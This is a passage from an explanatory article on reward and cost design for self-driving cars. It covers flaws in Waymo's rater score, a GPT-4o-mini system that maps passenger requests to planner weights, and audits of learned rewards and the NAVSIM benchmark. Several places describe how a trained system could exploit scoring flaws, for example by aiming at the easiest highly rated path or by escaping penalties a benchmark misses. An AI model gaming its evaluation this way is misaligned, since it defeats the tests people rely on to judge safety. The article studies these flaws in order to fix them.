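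Xu and colleagues present the rater score as a way to compare research systems, not as the objective of Waymo's robotaxis, but researchers also train on it. Poutine, which used the score as its reward, reached 7.99 on the hidden test scenes. AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path, reached 7.56, though the two systems also learned from different data. Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that training works best when the reward matches the test. A flaw in the test also does the most harm when the reward matches it.

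Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, found two such flaws while training a system for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The score checks a path at only two moments, so the path can stray between them. The score also uses only the best match among three rated paths, so a system can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to reach. For training, they checked the path every second and blended the three ratings, but they kept the standard score for testing.

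Their paper argues that demonstrations "record what happened, not what should have happened". The drives that people or Waymo's cars had made in these scenes score 8.13, so raters often preferred something else. Systems trained on one recorded path per scene tend to propose small variations of that path, which leaves few real alternatives to choose between using the raters' preferences. The researchers therefore made their system propose eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as braking, accelerating and changing lanes. Training on the ratings then raised its score from about 7.7 to 8.2 on 100 driving sequences it hadn't trained on.

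Its score over all 438 sequences, most of which it had trained on, was 8.6. That gap suggests it had partly learned the ratings of particular scenes. The official test scenes are a stricter check because Waymo keeps their ratings hidden. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a score of 7.84 on those scenes was still enough to rank among the ten best published methods in October 2026.

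### Telling the car to be conservative

Passengers could also say what they want. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, whose cost function appeared at the start, built a system in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, turns such requests into weights on its terms. The model receives a description of each cost term, the current weights, a description of the scene and a few rules of thumb, such as lowering the penalty on acceleration if the car needs to speed up quickly.

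The model then sets each of six weights to a whole number up to 10 and chooses a target speed. It describes the change in everyday language, and the planner uses the new weights only after the passenger agrees. The model can't change the very large penalty on risky paths.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tried eight requests in one simulated merge. These are four of the results:

| Request | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Steering rate (rad/s) | Time to merge (s) |
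|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be conservative." | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 10.4 |
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 10.2 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 10.0 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 3.52 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 10.0 |

"Be conservative" produced the slowest of the eight merges, but the car sped up and braked as hard on average as it did for the passenger who was very late. The dizzy passenger got more acceleration and quicker steering than the one who had recovered, even though the model had raised the penalties on both. The paper reports that comfort requests reduced acceleration and steering speed, but these figures show the opposite. The differences are small and come from one scene, so they may show only that a sensible change in weights doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

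The software divides each number the model picks by the average of all six, so raising one lowers the other final weights. The model gave collision risk a 5 out of 10 for two passengers, but after the division the weight was about 86 for the dizzy passenger and 115 for the late one. The late passenger's weight on speed had risen even more. A passenger who approves a description such as "smoother turns" has no way to notice how the division changes the other weights.

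In a second test, which used descriptions of the scene, the car had to let an uncooperative vehicle pass before merging from a ramp. With a description that put safety first, it gave way but was slow to regain speed after the merge. With weights based on a description of the car as already merged and at no immediate risk of collision, it crashed into the other vehicle despite the fixed penalty on risky paths. Switching from the first description to the second at the right moment produced a good merge.

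In this design, a mistake about the scene can change the objective as well as the forecast. One wrong sentence lowers the weight on collisions with everything nearby, whereas an ordinary planner that misses a vehicle still gives the usual weight to collisions with the vehicles it detects.

Newer language models would probably choose better numbers than GPT-4o-mini, but they could still set only these six weights. A passenger who asked the car to be careful around school buses could at best make it more careful everywhere. The learned objective represents the model's interpretation of the passenger's words, using only terms that an engineer has already written. The tests involved no passengers, and all the driving was simulated.

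### Checking a learned objective in a new scene

Knox and colleagues' comparison of arriving, crashing and staying parked also works on a learned reward, because it needs only the reward's output for three drives. If the reward is a weighted sum, an engineer can do the calculation by hand. An engineer can also run the three drives through a neural network, but its output for the crash may be close to a guess, because recordings of expert drivers contain few crashes.

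Engineers can also stage pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. Driving past the school bus should score higher than waiting when its stop arm is folded and no lights are flashing, and lower when the arm is out. If the order doesn't reverse, the reward has failed to capture the rule about school buses, however well it predicts ordinary driving. The same test works for a line of cones or a police officer's raised hand. Each pair costs far less than a recall, but it tests only something that an engineer has thought of.

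A team could look for problems nobody has thought of by training several rewards on different parts of the data and searching for scenes in which the rewards score different paths highest. People could then judge those scenes, much as He and Dragan's software queries its designer about the most informative ones. This fails when all the rewards have the same gap. If none of the recordings includes a police car weaving across a freeway, overtaking it may score highest under every reward.

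The scoring software needs checking too. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) audited NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a few seconds of driving and scores the result. The audit included a planner that couldn't see the road. Its paths matched the recorded ones poorly, yet in some cases the benchmark ranked it highest. NAVSIM doesn't penalise a fault if the reference drive has the same fault, so when the simulation failed for both, the blind planner wasn't penalised. This planner hadn't learned to exploit the score, but software trained to maximise it might have. Testing a blind planner is easy, and everyone knows in advance roughly where it should rank.
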